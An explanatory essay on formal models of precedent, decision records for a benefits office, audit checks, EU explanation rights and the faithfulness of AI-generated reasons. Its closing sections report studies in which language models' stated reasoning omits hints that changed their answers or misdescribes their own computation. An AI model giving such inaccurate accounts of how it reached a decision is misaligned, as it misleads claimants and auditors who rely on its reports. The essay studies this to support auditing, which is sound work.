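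Often there is no perfect precedent. The best one available may have had a shorter journey, for example, while the new job has a permanent contract. An explanation can still cite that precedent if it adds that the contract compensates for the longer journey. Van Woerkom's dissertation has a section on how to specify this compensation relation. The specification matters because "the contract compensates for the journey" is itself a judgment about weight. If the programmer supplies it, the explanation no longer rests on past decisions alone. Even a perfect precedent shows only that the prediction agrees with the data, not that the system reached it by this reasoning.

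A large set of cases may contain few useful precedents. Suppose each case has ten independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. The chance that one randomly chosen case is at least as favourable as another on every feature is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 1 in 18. With twenty features it is about 1 in 315. Real features are seldom independent, so actual figures will differ, but describing cases in more detail usually leaves fewer of them comparable.

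The comparison can also show whether the data are inconsistent, as they are if one job was recorded as suitable and another with more pros and fewer cons was not. Van Woerkom programmed this test with the solver Z3 and examined data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. His other material includes datasets on tort and welfare law.

He also studied the consistency of generalised linear models, a family of statistical methods that start by adding up weighted features. Suppose such a model gives every pro a positive weight and every con a negative one, and calls a job suitable when the total exceeds a fixed threshold. It can never produce a conflict, because adding a pro or removing a con cannot lower the total. This holds even if the weights are absurd, so a system that gives one euro of extra pay more weight than a serious health risk will pass the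 test.

A conflict between past decisions may come from the way the office keeps its records. Suppose it accepted a job 70 minutes away and rejected an otherwise identical one 110 minutes away. These decisions are consistent, but if the database stores both trips as "one to two hours", it contains two identical cases with opposite outcomes. Van Woerkom examined the effect of such grouping, called binning, in his study of COMPAS. An auditor who finds conflicts in stored decisions should look up the original values before concluding that officials weighed the reasons differently.

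### Decisions in steps

The models described so far go straight from the factors to the outcome. Derivations in reason-based logic also pass through intermediate conclusions, such as that a journey is long. CATO, a successor to HYPO that taught law students to argue from cases, represented such steps with a factor hierarchy, in which lower factors count for or against more abstract ones. In van Woerkom's bail example, the risk of reoffending itself results from weighing the defendant's criminal record, sex and education.

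Canavotto and Horty (2023) extended the reason model to hierarchies. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes a court in this extended model as starting from the basic facts and resolving only the questions they raise. The court works up from the lowest questions in the hierarchy, using each answer as a factor for the questions above it. It states a rule for each question, and each of these smaller decisions can constrain later courts.

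Counting intermediate findings as well as final outcomes can make a difference to later cases. Suppose a job was over three hours away but the employer ran a free shuttle bus. The office found the journey burdensome despite the bus, but called the job suitable because it paid more. The next job has the same journey and the same bus but no higher pay. If only the final outcome of the first case counts, that case doesn't show that the distance outweighs the bus, because the higher pay outweighed the reasons against the job. If the intermediate finding counts too, the office has to call the second journey burdensome as well.

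Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson disagree, holding that only decisions on a case's main legal issues can bind later courts, not those on the factors below them. The benefits example supports Canavotto and Horty's view, at least when the claimant could have contested the finding about her journey. It is less convincing when she had no reason to contest it. A claimant who wins because of a health risk is unlikely to appeal against a remark that her journey was easy, so nobody will have tested the remark before it becomes a precedent.

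A court may also leave a question in the hierarchy undecided. In Van Woerkom's example, a judge can refuse bail because the defendant has no local ties and has previously failed to appear in court, without assessing the risk that he will reoffend. A record must distinguish "no risk" from "risk not assessed". Otherwise, later readers could cite the case for a finding that the judge never made.

Di Florio and colleagues combine this stepwise account with their formal models of classifiers, which assign an outcome to every possible case. Their earlier models described a case by its facts and the court that decided it, and used time and court rank to determine which precedents were binding and to settle conflicts. The 2025 model also includes the rules that courts used, and an example shows how to add time and rank to it. Including rank suits the benefits office, where a tribunal's decision should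 bind an official but an official's should not bind a tribunal. The paper is a formal proposal and is not meant to settle the dispute between Canavotto and Horty and their critics.

### Biased or mistaken precedents

Past decisions may have been wrong. Suppose for years officials sent parents of young children to distant jobs whenever the pay was higher, and gave higher pay as their only reason. The reason model then gives pay priority over the journey and childcare together. Every parent with such an offer has to accept it, including parents whose offers have advantages that the earlier jobs lacked.

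On Lamond's account, a later official has to treat the first decision as correct, even if she thinks it was mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes this as practical authority. A practical authority gives people a reason to follow it even after they find an error, whereas a theoretical authority, such as a good textbook, only gives evidence about the right answer and can be ignored where it is wrong. The usual defence of following past decisions is that people can predict what officials will do and similar claimants are treated alike. In the parents' case, though, treating claimants alike means that the office repeats the same injustice.

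The better reply is that someone must have the power to overrule a precedent. Roth acknowledges that his theory does not cover departures from precedents with undesirable results, which legal systems normally leave to the judge's discretion. Hage's version allows such departures, because it treats a precedent as only a reason for a weighing statement. The official can enter the hardship to parents as a reason against that statement, together with a premise that this reason prevails. The record will then show that she departed from earlier decisions and why.

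Checking for conflicts can reveal some kinds of bias. If officials were harsher towards claimants with foreign names, and names are not among the factors, the record will probably contain pairs of claimants with the same factors and different outcomes. But if officials were equally harsh to every parent, their decisions will be consistent, and the check will not reveal the bias.

### Choosing the factors

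A precedent can supply weights only after someone has decided which facts are factors and which side each favours. If the office has no factor for childcare, no official can distinguish a parent's case on that ground. Van Woerkom's hierarchy for bail includes being male as a factor in the risk of reoffending. Research may support the statistical connection, but past cases alone cannot settle the legal and moral question of whether a judge may hold a defendant's sex against him.

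Too much freedom to add factors is as harmful as too little. Any two conflicting decisions about different people become consistent if the drafter can find some difference between the people and add it to the rule as a factor. For example, an official who rejected one of two identical jobs could find that the claimant in that case lived north of the river, and the model would then treat "north of the river" as a reason against the job.

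The office can limit this by fixing its list of factors before it looks at the outcomes, and by requiring a justification for every later addition. It would also have to check which earlier cases had the new factor. If the claimants in ten accepted cases lived north of the river too, the new factor creates ten new conflicts instead of explaining one away. Roth accepts that the relevant features vary between areas of law, and his theory makes every comparison relative to a chosen set of them, which he calls the comparison basis. This lets a claimant see the choice and object to it, but does not make the choice correct.

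### Conflicting precedents

Horty's definition assumes that the existing decisions are consistent, but a busy office's decisions rarely are. Suppose a careless official rejects a job because of its long journey, although it pays more and has no other drawback. This conflicts with case 1. If the office applied the definition literally, no later case would have a permissible outcome, even one about an unrelated benefit, because no new decision can make an inconsistent collection consistent.

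A weaker rule avoids this by requiring only that a new decision create no conflict between two sets of factors that did not conflict before. The office can then decide unrelated matters again, and the remaining priorities still bind it. But the next claimant with higher pay and a long journey loses her protection, because pay and the journey already conflict and the office may decide her case either way.

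In Hage's version, the two precedents are reasons for opposite weighing statements. As with the provisions about the religious procession, the drafter has to make each precedent a reason against the statement the other supports, or both statements will follow. Then neither follows until another premise settles which precedent is stronger. The obvious grounds are rank and date. If a tribunal decided case 1, its decision should prevail over the careless official's, even if nine other officials have since copied the official's decision.

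When the conflicting decisions have the same rank, the later one might prevail, as a later statute prevails over an earlier one. This rule works for a court that deliberately changed its position, but it is a poor one for an office where the later official had not read the earlier file, because her oversight would become the office's policy. The office therefore needs to know whether she considered the earlier decision, and a record of her reasons will show this only if she had to list the precedents she departed from.

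## How can an auditor check a record of reasons?

If officials have to list the precedents they depart from, an auditor can look for any they left out. The auditor can do the same with the facts, rules and reasons behind a decision if officials have to list those too.

Take job a from the theory of suitable jobs. It resembles the woman's old job and pays better, but it is more than three hours from her home. She turned it down as unsuitable, and the office stopped her payments because it found the job suitable. A record of the office's decision could have these fields:

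| Field | Entry for job a |
|---|---|
| Outcome | `Suitable(a)`, with the official's name and the date |
| Facts, with evidence | `Over_three_hours(a)`: railway timetable, 3 hours 20 minutes; `Similar_work(a)` and `Higher_pay(a)`: her old contract and the new offer |
| Rules, with source and version | The distance, pay and travel rules, each with the regulation it comes from |
| Rules set aside, with grounds | None |
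| Reasons | Similar work at higher pay (pro), long journey (con) |
| Weighing statement, with its authority | Similar work at higher pay outweighs a long journey: the minister's guidance, and the section of the act that permits it |
| Derivation | Each line, with the inference rule and the earlier lines it uses |
| Theory | The version of the full theory in force that day |

The date matters because an official can always find reasons afterwards. US courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it decided and distrust reasons supplied later, according to Brandes's *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a proposal for what decision records should contain. The office also has to keep each version of its theory. If it publishes a digital fingerprint of each version on the day of adoption, anyone can detect a later change.

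### Six checks

An auditor can work through the record in the following order:

| Check | What the record alone shows | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts supported? | Whether each fact cites evidence | The evidence, and a way to confirm it |
| Is each rule valid and authorised? | Whether each rule cites a source | The legal text, to see that it was in force and that the rule matches it |
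| Does each step follow? | Whether each line follows from the lines it cites | Nothing |
| Is an exclusion derivable? | Only the exclusions that the office listed | The whole theory |
| Is a con missing? | Only the cons that the office listed | The whole theory, and the outside world for facts that nobody entered |
| Who authorised the weighing statement? | Whether the record names someone | The law that gives this person the power |

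The derivation for job a has 18 lines after the premises when written out like the derivation of Peter's punishment. An auditor can verify ten of them by comparing each with the lines it cites. The other eight also depend on something *not* being derivable. For three of them, it is an exclusion. For the five that draw a conclusion from weighing reasons, it is a further reason. Four of these five weighings concern whether each of the three rules applies and whether the journey is long. In those four, all the listed reasons are on one side, so a reader may not notice that any weighing took place.

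To test these eight assumptions, the auditor has a program work out everything the theory implies about job a, then compares the resulting exclusions and reasons with those in the record. The program will finish because the theory of suitable jobs is finite and non-circular, though no program can do this for every theory. The comparison should cover reasons against applying a rule as well as cons. If the office had found the job unsuitable, the woman would want the auditor to look for missing pros too.

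A program can check the steps of every record the office produces, and with access to the theory it can also search for exclusions and missing reasons. People have to check the evidence and the authority, so a large office could make these checks only for a sample of records or when a claimant complains.

### Three planted faults

Suppose someone plants a different fault in each of three copies of the record for job a.

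One copy contains a false step, in which the rule about remote work excludes the travel rule. `Suitable(a)` is then derived by A6 because no con is left. The exclusion does not follow because the listed facts do not include `Remote(a)`, and a program can find this fault from the record alone.

The conclusion is still correct under the office's theory, since the weighing statement also leads to it, so an auditor who only compared outcomes would find nothing wrong. The fault still harms the woman, because the record doesn't show that her case depends on a weighing statement, which she could have contested before a tribunal. The official could also cover up the false step by adding `Remote(a)` to the facts. Every line would then follow, and the auditor would have to read the job description or phone the employer to find out that nobody can do this job from home.

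Another copy omits a care duty. The woman looks after her disabled brother every evening, and she could not get home in time from job a. The theory has a rule that makes such a clash count against a job:

`Valid(rule(care, care_clash(x), ~suitable(x)))`

Each line of the record follows from the lines it cites, because the weighing statement matches the two reasons listed. Whether the auditor can find the omission depends on where the information about the care duty is:

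| What the office has | How an auditor can find the omission |
|---|---|
| The clash and the care rule are both in the theory | Derive the missing con from the theory |
| The clash is on her application form, but nobody entered it in the theory | Read the form and compare it with the facts |
| The clash is in the theory, but no valid rule makes it count | Argue that the law requires such a rule |
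| The office knows nothing about her brother | Ask her |

The logic can detect only the omission in the top row. The application form shows that an auditor has to check both whether each listed fact has support and whether the file contains relevant facts missing from the list. Once the clash is among the cons, the office cannot draw a conclusion about job a until someone with the necessary authority weighs the care duty and the journey together against pay and similarity.

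In the last copy, the software contractor wrote the weighing statement, and neither the minister nor the office adopted it. Its formula is identical to the authorised one, so the facts, rules, steps, exclusions and reasons all pass the auditor's checks. If the record names no source for the statement, the auditor can immediately see that the source is missing. If it names the contractor, or wrongly names the minister, the auditor has to look up who may decide such questions and what the minister adopted.

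The drafter can make part of this check formal by treating authority as the condition of a rule:

`Valid(rule(mandate, adopted(p, r1, r2, c) & competent(p, c), outweighs(r1, r2, c)))`

Under this rule, if a person `p` has adopted a comparison and is competent to decide the question `c`, this is a reason for the weighing statement. The theory would contain the premise that the contractor adopted the comparison, but not that the contractor is competent. The weighing statement would then lack support, and it would not follow that job a is suitable. This check works only if the program rejects weighing statements entered directly as premises. Competence is still a premise, so the auditor has to check it against the law.

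Some faults would survive all six checks. The minister's comparison may be unreasonable although he had the power to make it. The official may have stopped the payments to meet a monthly target, then completed a perfect record. Brandes's distinction between four properties of a record helps to sort such cases:

- **Conformance** is what a general-purpose program can check, such as whether the fields contain something and agree with each other.
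- **Adequacy** means that a reader can use the record to explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it.
- **Fidelity** means that the record is true, including about the grounds on which the official decided.
- **Merits** concern whether the decision was right.

The monthly target is a failure of fidelity, and the unreasonable comparison is a failure on the merits. Brandes considers a record sufficient if it has adequacy and fidelity, so a sufficient record may document a wrong decision. A reader can then use the record to find the error.

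Two of Brandes's invented records show the limits of automatic checks. In one, annotators had disagreed about how to label an item in a dataset, and Brandes rewrote the record so that they appeared unanimous. It passed all of his checks. Only another source, such as the annotation software's log, would expose the change. The other record applies a rule that a change to a clinical trial's registered outcome is material if it was made after enrolment began. The decision treats a change as material even though the dates in the record show that it was made before enrolment. His checks accept this record too, because they do not apply the rule. If the record were written in reason-based logic, its rules would be formal, so a program that checks the steps would find the error, provided that the theory contains the dates and a way to compare them.

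Checking fidelity always requires evidence from outside the record. Brandes cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. For the benefits office, useful outside evidence would include the employer's advertisement, the claimant's own copy of her form, and messages officials sent each other before the decision.

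### Ten questions for a record

From the four uses in his definition of adequacy, Brandes derives ten questions that a decision record should answer. He argues for each one by leaving it out and asking which use then fails. The record for job a answers some of them through its derivation, but the office has to add the rest:

| Question | Answer for job a |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The office asserted that job a is suitable |
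| Why was this unsettled? | The journey conflicts with pay and similarity |
| What material did the decider use? | The listed facts and evidence |
| Who decided? | The named official |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The rules, the weighing statement and the derivation |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | Suitable; the office must add that this covers only the present offer |
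| What does the status not establish? | The office must add, for example, that it has not assessed her qualifications |
| What must stay true? | The premises, and the eight assumptions that nothing else is derivable |
| Can someone re-derive the decision? | Yes, with the theory in force that day |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | The office must add the tribunal and the deadline |

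To test his own record format, Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three synthetic records, each version with one defect. Standard validation, which compares a record with a list of required fields and their types, rejected the 51 versions that lacked a required field and accepted the other 113. His four checks together rejected all 164. He points out that this result was built in, because he designed the format, the defects and the checks. He learned more by emptying the records as far as validation allowed. A record was still valid when all 19 fields that hold the answers to the ten questions were blank.

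Real records have similar weaknesses. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they restrict content, and they submit these statements to a public database. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The sample is tiny compared with the more than 4.7 billion statements in the database, and 23 of the 25 came from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. Still, a benefits office could easily have the same problem. If its software requires an official to enter the source of the weighing statement before saving a record, she may type "guidance" every time.

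### Decision artifacts and reasoning traces

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) compared a detailed decision record with the ordinary log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed change to a computer cluster at a time. The detailed record comes from his system for choosing how an AI agent should carry out a task. The system removes the options that violate a policy, ranks the rest, and stores its choice in a "decision artifact" with the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them.

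He asked six questions of each record: whether the request was admitted, which option the system used, what else it considered, why it rejected each alternative, whether a compliant alternative existed, and whether one can re-derive the decision. He could answer all six from the artifact but only two from the log, which showed whether the request was admitted and why a proposal was rejected.

Chernov designed this small test himself and chose its questions. It covered ten decisions, each between two options. An admission controller is never given the alternatives, so its log could not contain answers to questions about them. The artifact got a full score, but the example Chernov prints is incomplete by his own definition. Of the seven contents he lists, it has three in full and three in part, and it lacks a snapshot of the circumstances. Its rationale for the choice is a score of 2.00, with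 no reasons given for that score.

Chernov also re-derived all ten decisions from their artifacts alone, but he repeated only the last step, picking the highest-ranked option among those recorded as complying with the policy. He assumed the recorded policy results were correct. For job a, the equivalent would be to accept the false statement that the travel rule is excluded, and then confirm that suitability follows by A6.

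Chernov's better evidence comes from a test in which other people had supplied the answers. He translated policies from a public library into his system's rules and compared the results with the library's own verdicts. They agreed in 37 of 42 cases. The other five were wrong because his rules could not limit an exemption to the item it covered. After he corrected this, all 42 agreed. He notes that inspection had not revealed the defect. The 1994 version of `Excluded` has a similar flaw, since it switches off a rule for everybody. A benefits office could likewise run its theory on cases that a tribunal has already decided, which might expose wrong rules that look correct on paper.

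*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording the reasoning of AI agents. Each record lists the claim, its premises, the warrants that connect them to the claim, the evidence, possible defeaters, missing items and a verdict. An agent may not make a lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan, until such a record exists. Nobody can edit a stored record, and corrections appear as linked revisions. If the benefits office worked this way, an auditor could see whether it had added a weighing statement only after the woman complained.

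TRACE treats the verdict that a claim has enough support as separate from the authority to act on that claim. For example, a program could find job a suitable while an official still decided whether to stop the payments. Brandes observes that TRACE leaves authority outside the record, so an auditor could not tell from the record alone that a contractor wrote the weighing statement. Chang and Chang offer worked illustrations and a plan for experiments but make no claim about how well the format performs.

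### Explaining automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. A benefits office would probably rely on the last of these, and the legislation must provide suitable safeguards. Where Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

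The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman called CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight. The information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

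The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons that led to it. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The phrase "equal weight" in CK's information is compatible with any result unless she knows which facts counted for her and which against. A reason record would have marked each reason as a pro or a con. She could then have seen, without access to the company's software, that a conclusion that she is not creditworthy does not follow from reasons that all support her creditworthiness.

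But to comply, an office would have to summarise the 18 lines about job a for the woman rather than send them all. In its letter, the office could explain that the job resembles her old one and pays more, that the long journey counts against it, and that the minister's guidance gives more weight to pay and similarity. It could add that it would have found the job unsuitable if the job had paid no more than her old one. The office can work this out by removing `Higher_pay(a)` and running the theory again, since the journey is then the only reason left. The CJEU likewise suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The full record would remain available for a dispute, and an auditor could compare the letter with it.

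The logic cannot guarantee that the recorded reasons were "actually applied". They were if the program derived its decision from the theory, but they may not have been if a trained model made the decision and someone added the derivation afterwards.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits among these systems. The amended Act lists knowledge-based systems as a type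 of AI, so using logic instead of machine learning does not by itself exempt a program.

The person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the main elements of the decision and of the AI system's role in it. A reason record contains the main elements, namely the facts, reasons and weighing statement. To explain the system's role, the office would also need to record who or what produced each entry. If a language model took the travel time from a job advertisement and an official confirmed it, the record should show both steps.

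Lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 adds, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion that the article's practical significance seems limited, since the CJEU already interprets Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that the overlap has grown but argue that Article 86 must reach further or it would have no purpose. In their view, it covers in principle any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome, even if an official makes the final decision. That would matter in a benefits office where officials review the program's proposals and usually accept them.

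On the wording of the EU AI Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, its original date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, but it does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

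The woman probably cannot rely on it yet, because the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An annex to the Act already lists the systems concerned, which could answer this objection, but the amended Article 111 raises another obstacle. If a high-risk system was in service before Chapter III applies, the Act generally binds its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the relevant date for benefits systems is 2 December 2027, every such system now in use falls under this provision. Providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance. Until a court or legislator clarifies the matter, the GDPR is the safer basis for her request.

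### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it did not have to tell CK more because its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making such a claim must still give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes this exclusion as illegal under EU law.

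A reason record reduces what a company needs to keep secret. An auditor can check a derivation without the source code, just as a reader can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician found it. The woman's own data and the published regulations are not the contractor's secrets. The contractor might still claim that the weighing statement is a trade secret, which EU law defines as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. That claim could succeed for a private credit assessor, but for a benefits office it would raise the question of why a contractor owns the policy the state uses to make decisions.

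Searching for exclusions and missing reasons is harder to do while keeping the theory secret, because the search needs all of it. A regulator or court could search it in confidence while the woman checks the steps and contests the reasons in her own case. Comparing her treatment with that of other claimants may also require their personal data. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert proposed that the company supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets also covers such data, so the court or authority can examine other people's cases without first showing them to the person who asked.

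## Do recorded reasons show why a trained model decided as it did?

An auditor could verify every line of the record for job a and still not know whether those reasons produced the decision. That depends on how the office connects a trained model and the record, which it can do in three main ways:

| What decides | What the record is | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| The logic, using facts that a model supplies | Faithful from those facts onward | The facts, and the rules and weighing statements in the theory |
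| A model, with a record written afterwards | A justification, which may or may not be faithful | Any gap between what influenced the model and what the record contains |
| A model, with a logical theory fitted to imitate it | An approximation | Cases where the theory and the model disagree, or agree on different grounds |

### When the logic decides

*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) uses the logic to decide questions of Dutch insolvency law. After a bankruptcy, the official who manages the debtor's estate may undo certain earlier transactions that harmed the creditors. For example, a director might sell the company car to himself a few months before the bankruptcy and set the price off against a loan he says he made to the company. A hand-written program in Catala, a programming language for statutes, determines whether the official may undo the sale. Language models read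 the case and supply the program's inputs, which are dates and answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sale was voluntary.

The derivation is faithful because the program reached its verdict by carrying it out. But the verdict can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong. In a test on ten cases, six or seven verdicts were correct, depending on the language model and the number of earlier judgments it received. Most came from a law journal that publishes legally interesting cases, so they were probably harder than average.

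The models did worst on questions about who knew, or should have known, that the transaction would harm the creditors. At most 16% of their "yes" answers to these questions were right. In one case, all three models found the debtor's knowledge unproven, so the program reached the wrong verdict even though it applied its rules correctly. The court had treated the knowledge as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it, but this was hard to infer from the text the models received.

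In the same case, the Mistral model wrote an explanation that placed a transaction from 2005 within one year of a bankruptcy in 2009. The program compared the dates and rejected the claim, but the explanation still contained the error. A benefits office with such a system should therefore record the program's derivation. If it sent the woman the model's text instead, she might contest a step that the decision did not rely on.

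Some of these inputs are also legal judgments rather than facts. Whether a sale was voluntary or harmed the creditors, for example, is often the question in dispute. Boven and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini and GPT-5.5 cited the same precedent for opposite answers about harm. In another, GPT-5.5 cited an earlier judgment to support its finding that a payment was voluntary, but it had given the same answer when it received no earlier judgments. A lawyer can check the citation, but it probably did not produce the answer. If the benefits office lets a model answer a question such as "is the journey too long for her?", the logic explains only what follows from the answer.

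### Accurate networks that had not learned the rules

A model that decides by itself may reach the right outcomes without using the right conditions. Trevor Bench-Capon showed this in 1993 with an invented welfare benefit that pays for visits to a spouse in hospital. A person is eligible if all six of these conditions hold:

- She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
- The person has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
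- The person is the patient's spouse.
- The person is not absent from the United Kingdom.
- The person has no more than £3,000 in capital.
- The person lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon generated 2,400 artificial cases and used them to train neural networks, which are programs that adjust numerical weights until their outputs fit the training examples. Each case described a person with 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones, and half of the people were eligible. In his type A data, each ineligible person was made to fail at least one condition and the remaining features were random, so ineligible people failed about four conditions on average. In type B data, they failed exactly one.

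The networks trained on type A data classified about 99% of new type A cases correctly, but only 72 to 77% of type B cases. Four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of type A cases correctly, because someone who was too young usually failed on other grounds too. Bench-Capon found that the networks had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance. The type B scores suggest they had missed even more, because a network that ignored only two conditions and was otherwise perfect would have scored 83%.

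Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and added tests for single conditions. In the age test, for example, everyone meets the other five conditions, so only age and gender determine eligibility. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for networks with one hidden layer:

| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age test | Distance test |
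|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A cases | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 type B cases | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 type A cases | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 type B cases | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Rejecting everybody would score 57.5% on the age test, which is better than the network in the top row did. Training with twenty times as much type A data raised the network's ordinary accuracy to 99.8% but left it poor at both conditions. Type B data helped much more, because each ineligible person in it shows the effect of a single condition.

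The same problem occurred with real law. Steging and colleagues formalised the Dutch rules on when someone must repair damage, using ten yes-or-no features that can form 1,024 different cases. They trained networks on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possible ones, and the networks scored 98 to 99% on an ordinary test. One legal condition is that the act can be imputed to the person. When only this condition failed, the networks with three hidden layers still predicted a duty to repair 87.5% of the time, by the authors' count. The reported accuracy scores for this test imply a lower error rate, between about half and three-quarters, which would still mean the networks had largely missed the condition.

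Records based on the statute would have given correct justifications for these networks' decisions in nearly every ordinary case. They would also have included imputability, which the networks largely ignored. Testing conditions one at a time can reveal this mismatch without access to a network's internal workings, but the tester must already know the conditions.

### Right answers with incomplete grounds

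Language models can write out their reasons, which researchers can also compare with the rules. In *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (2024), two legal experts read the explanations that a Llama 2 model gave for 16 correct answers about civil procedure. Only eight of the explanations matched the experts' own analysis.

A much larger test followed in September 2026. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, gave models written rules and the facts of a case and asked for a decision with reasons. The tasks came from four areas:

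- whether a policy applies to someone's situation
- what follows from a contract
- how an administrative rule applies to a case
- whether a basketball transaction complies with the league's rules

Some versions supplied only the relevant rules and evidence. Others added misleadingly similar passages or longer stretches of the original document.

Six models from the Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families each answered 904 prompts 16 times. A language model then extracted the claims from each response, and a fixed program compared them with a reference solution. For a justification to count as complete, it had to pass five checks:

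- **Rule use:** each judgment rests on the rules that govern it.
- **Condition:** the response contains every required judgment, and each is correct.
- **Evidence:** the case materials support those judgments.
- **Aggregation:** the response combines the judgments as the rules require, including exceptions.
- **Outcome:** the final decision is correct.

On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete justifications. The figure was 76.7% for the smallest DeepSeek model and 24.8% for the largest Qwen model, which decided 87.7% of cases correctly. Failures in rule use contributed most to the gap. Three experts reviewed a sample of the automatic labels, and their combined judgments matched 87% of the labels in the sample.

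In one illustration, two responses correctly reject an insurance claim. The first cites a missed deadline, although the insurer had validly waived it. The second accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover the loss. The claimant could successfully challenge the first response's reasoning, but the claim would still be rejected because the loss is not covered.

Some of the gap may be harmless. If a claim must meet three conditions and clearly fails one, a judge can stop there, but the benchmark still requires a judgment on the other two. When Zhao and colleagues calculated the gap without the aggregation check, it fell only to 35.7%. That figure may still include harmless shortcuts, because the check on conditions penalises them too. A shortcut is less acceptable in reason-based logic, where the office has to weigh all the reasons.

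Instructing the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced the average gap by only about two percentage points. Other models were also poor at spotting incomplete justifications. Given two correct answers, only one of which had complete grounds, the best of 18 existing evaluators would rank that one higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on the benchmark's labels reached 69%. An office that asks one language model to review another's reasons should therefore expect it to miss many incomplete justifications for correct answers.

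The benchmark compares the stated grounds with the rules, which is how one evaluates a justification. A response could pass all five checks even if something other than those grounds had determined the answer.

### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a simple example of a mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had also used a kind of lookup table for adding numbers of roughly that size. The school method justifies the answer 95, and anyone can check it, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model got there.

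For harder questions, models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To find out whether this text mentions what influenced the answer, researchers often plant a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

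Later results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, responses acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same responses also gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

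The text a claimant would see is much less informative than the reasoning before it. In a keyword count, Young found hints acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) contains a similar count for 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, and only in its answer in 0.5%. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint without treating it as a reason for its answer. Still, an office that keeps only the final explanation discards the part most likely to mention an improper influence.

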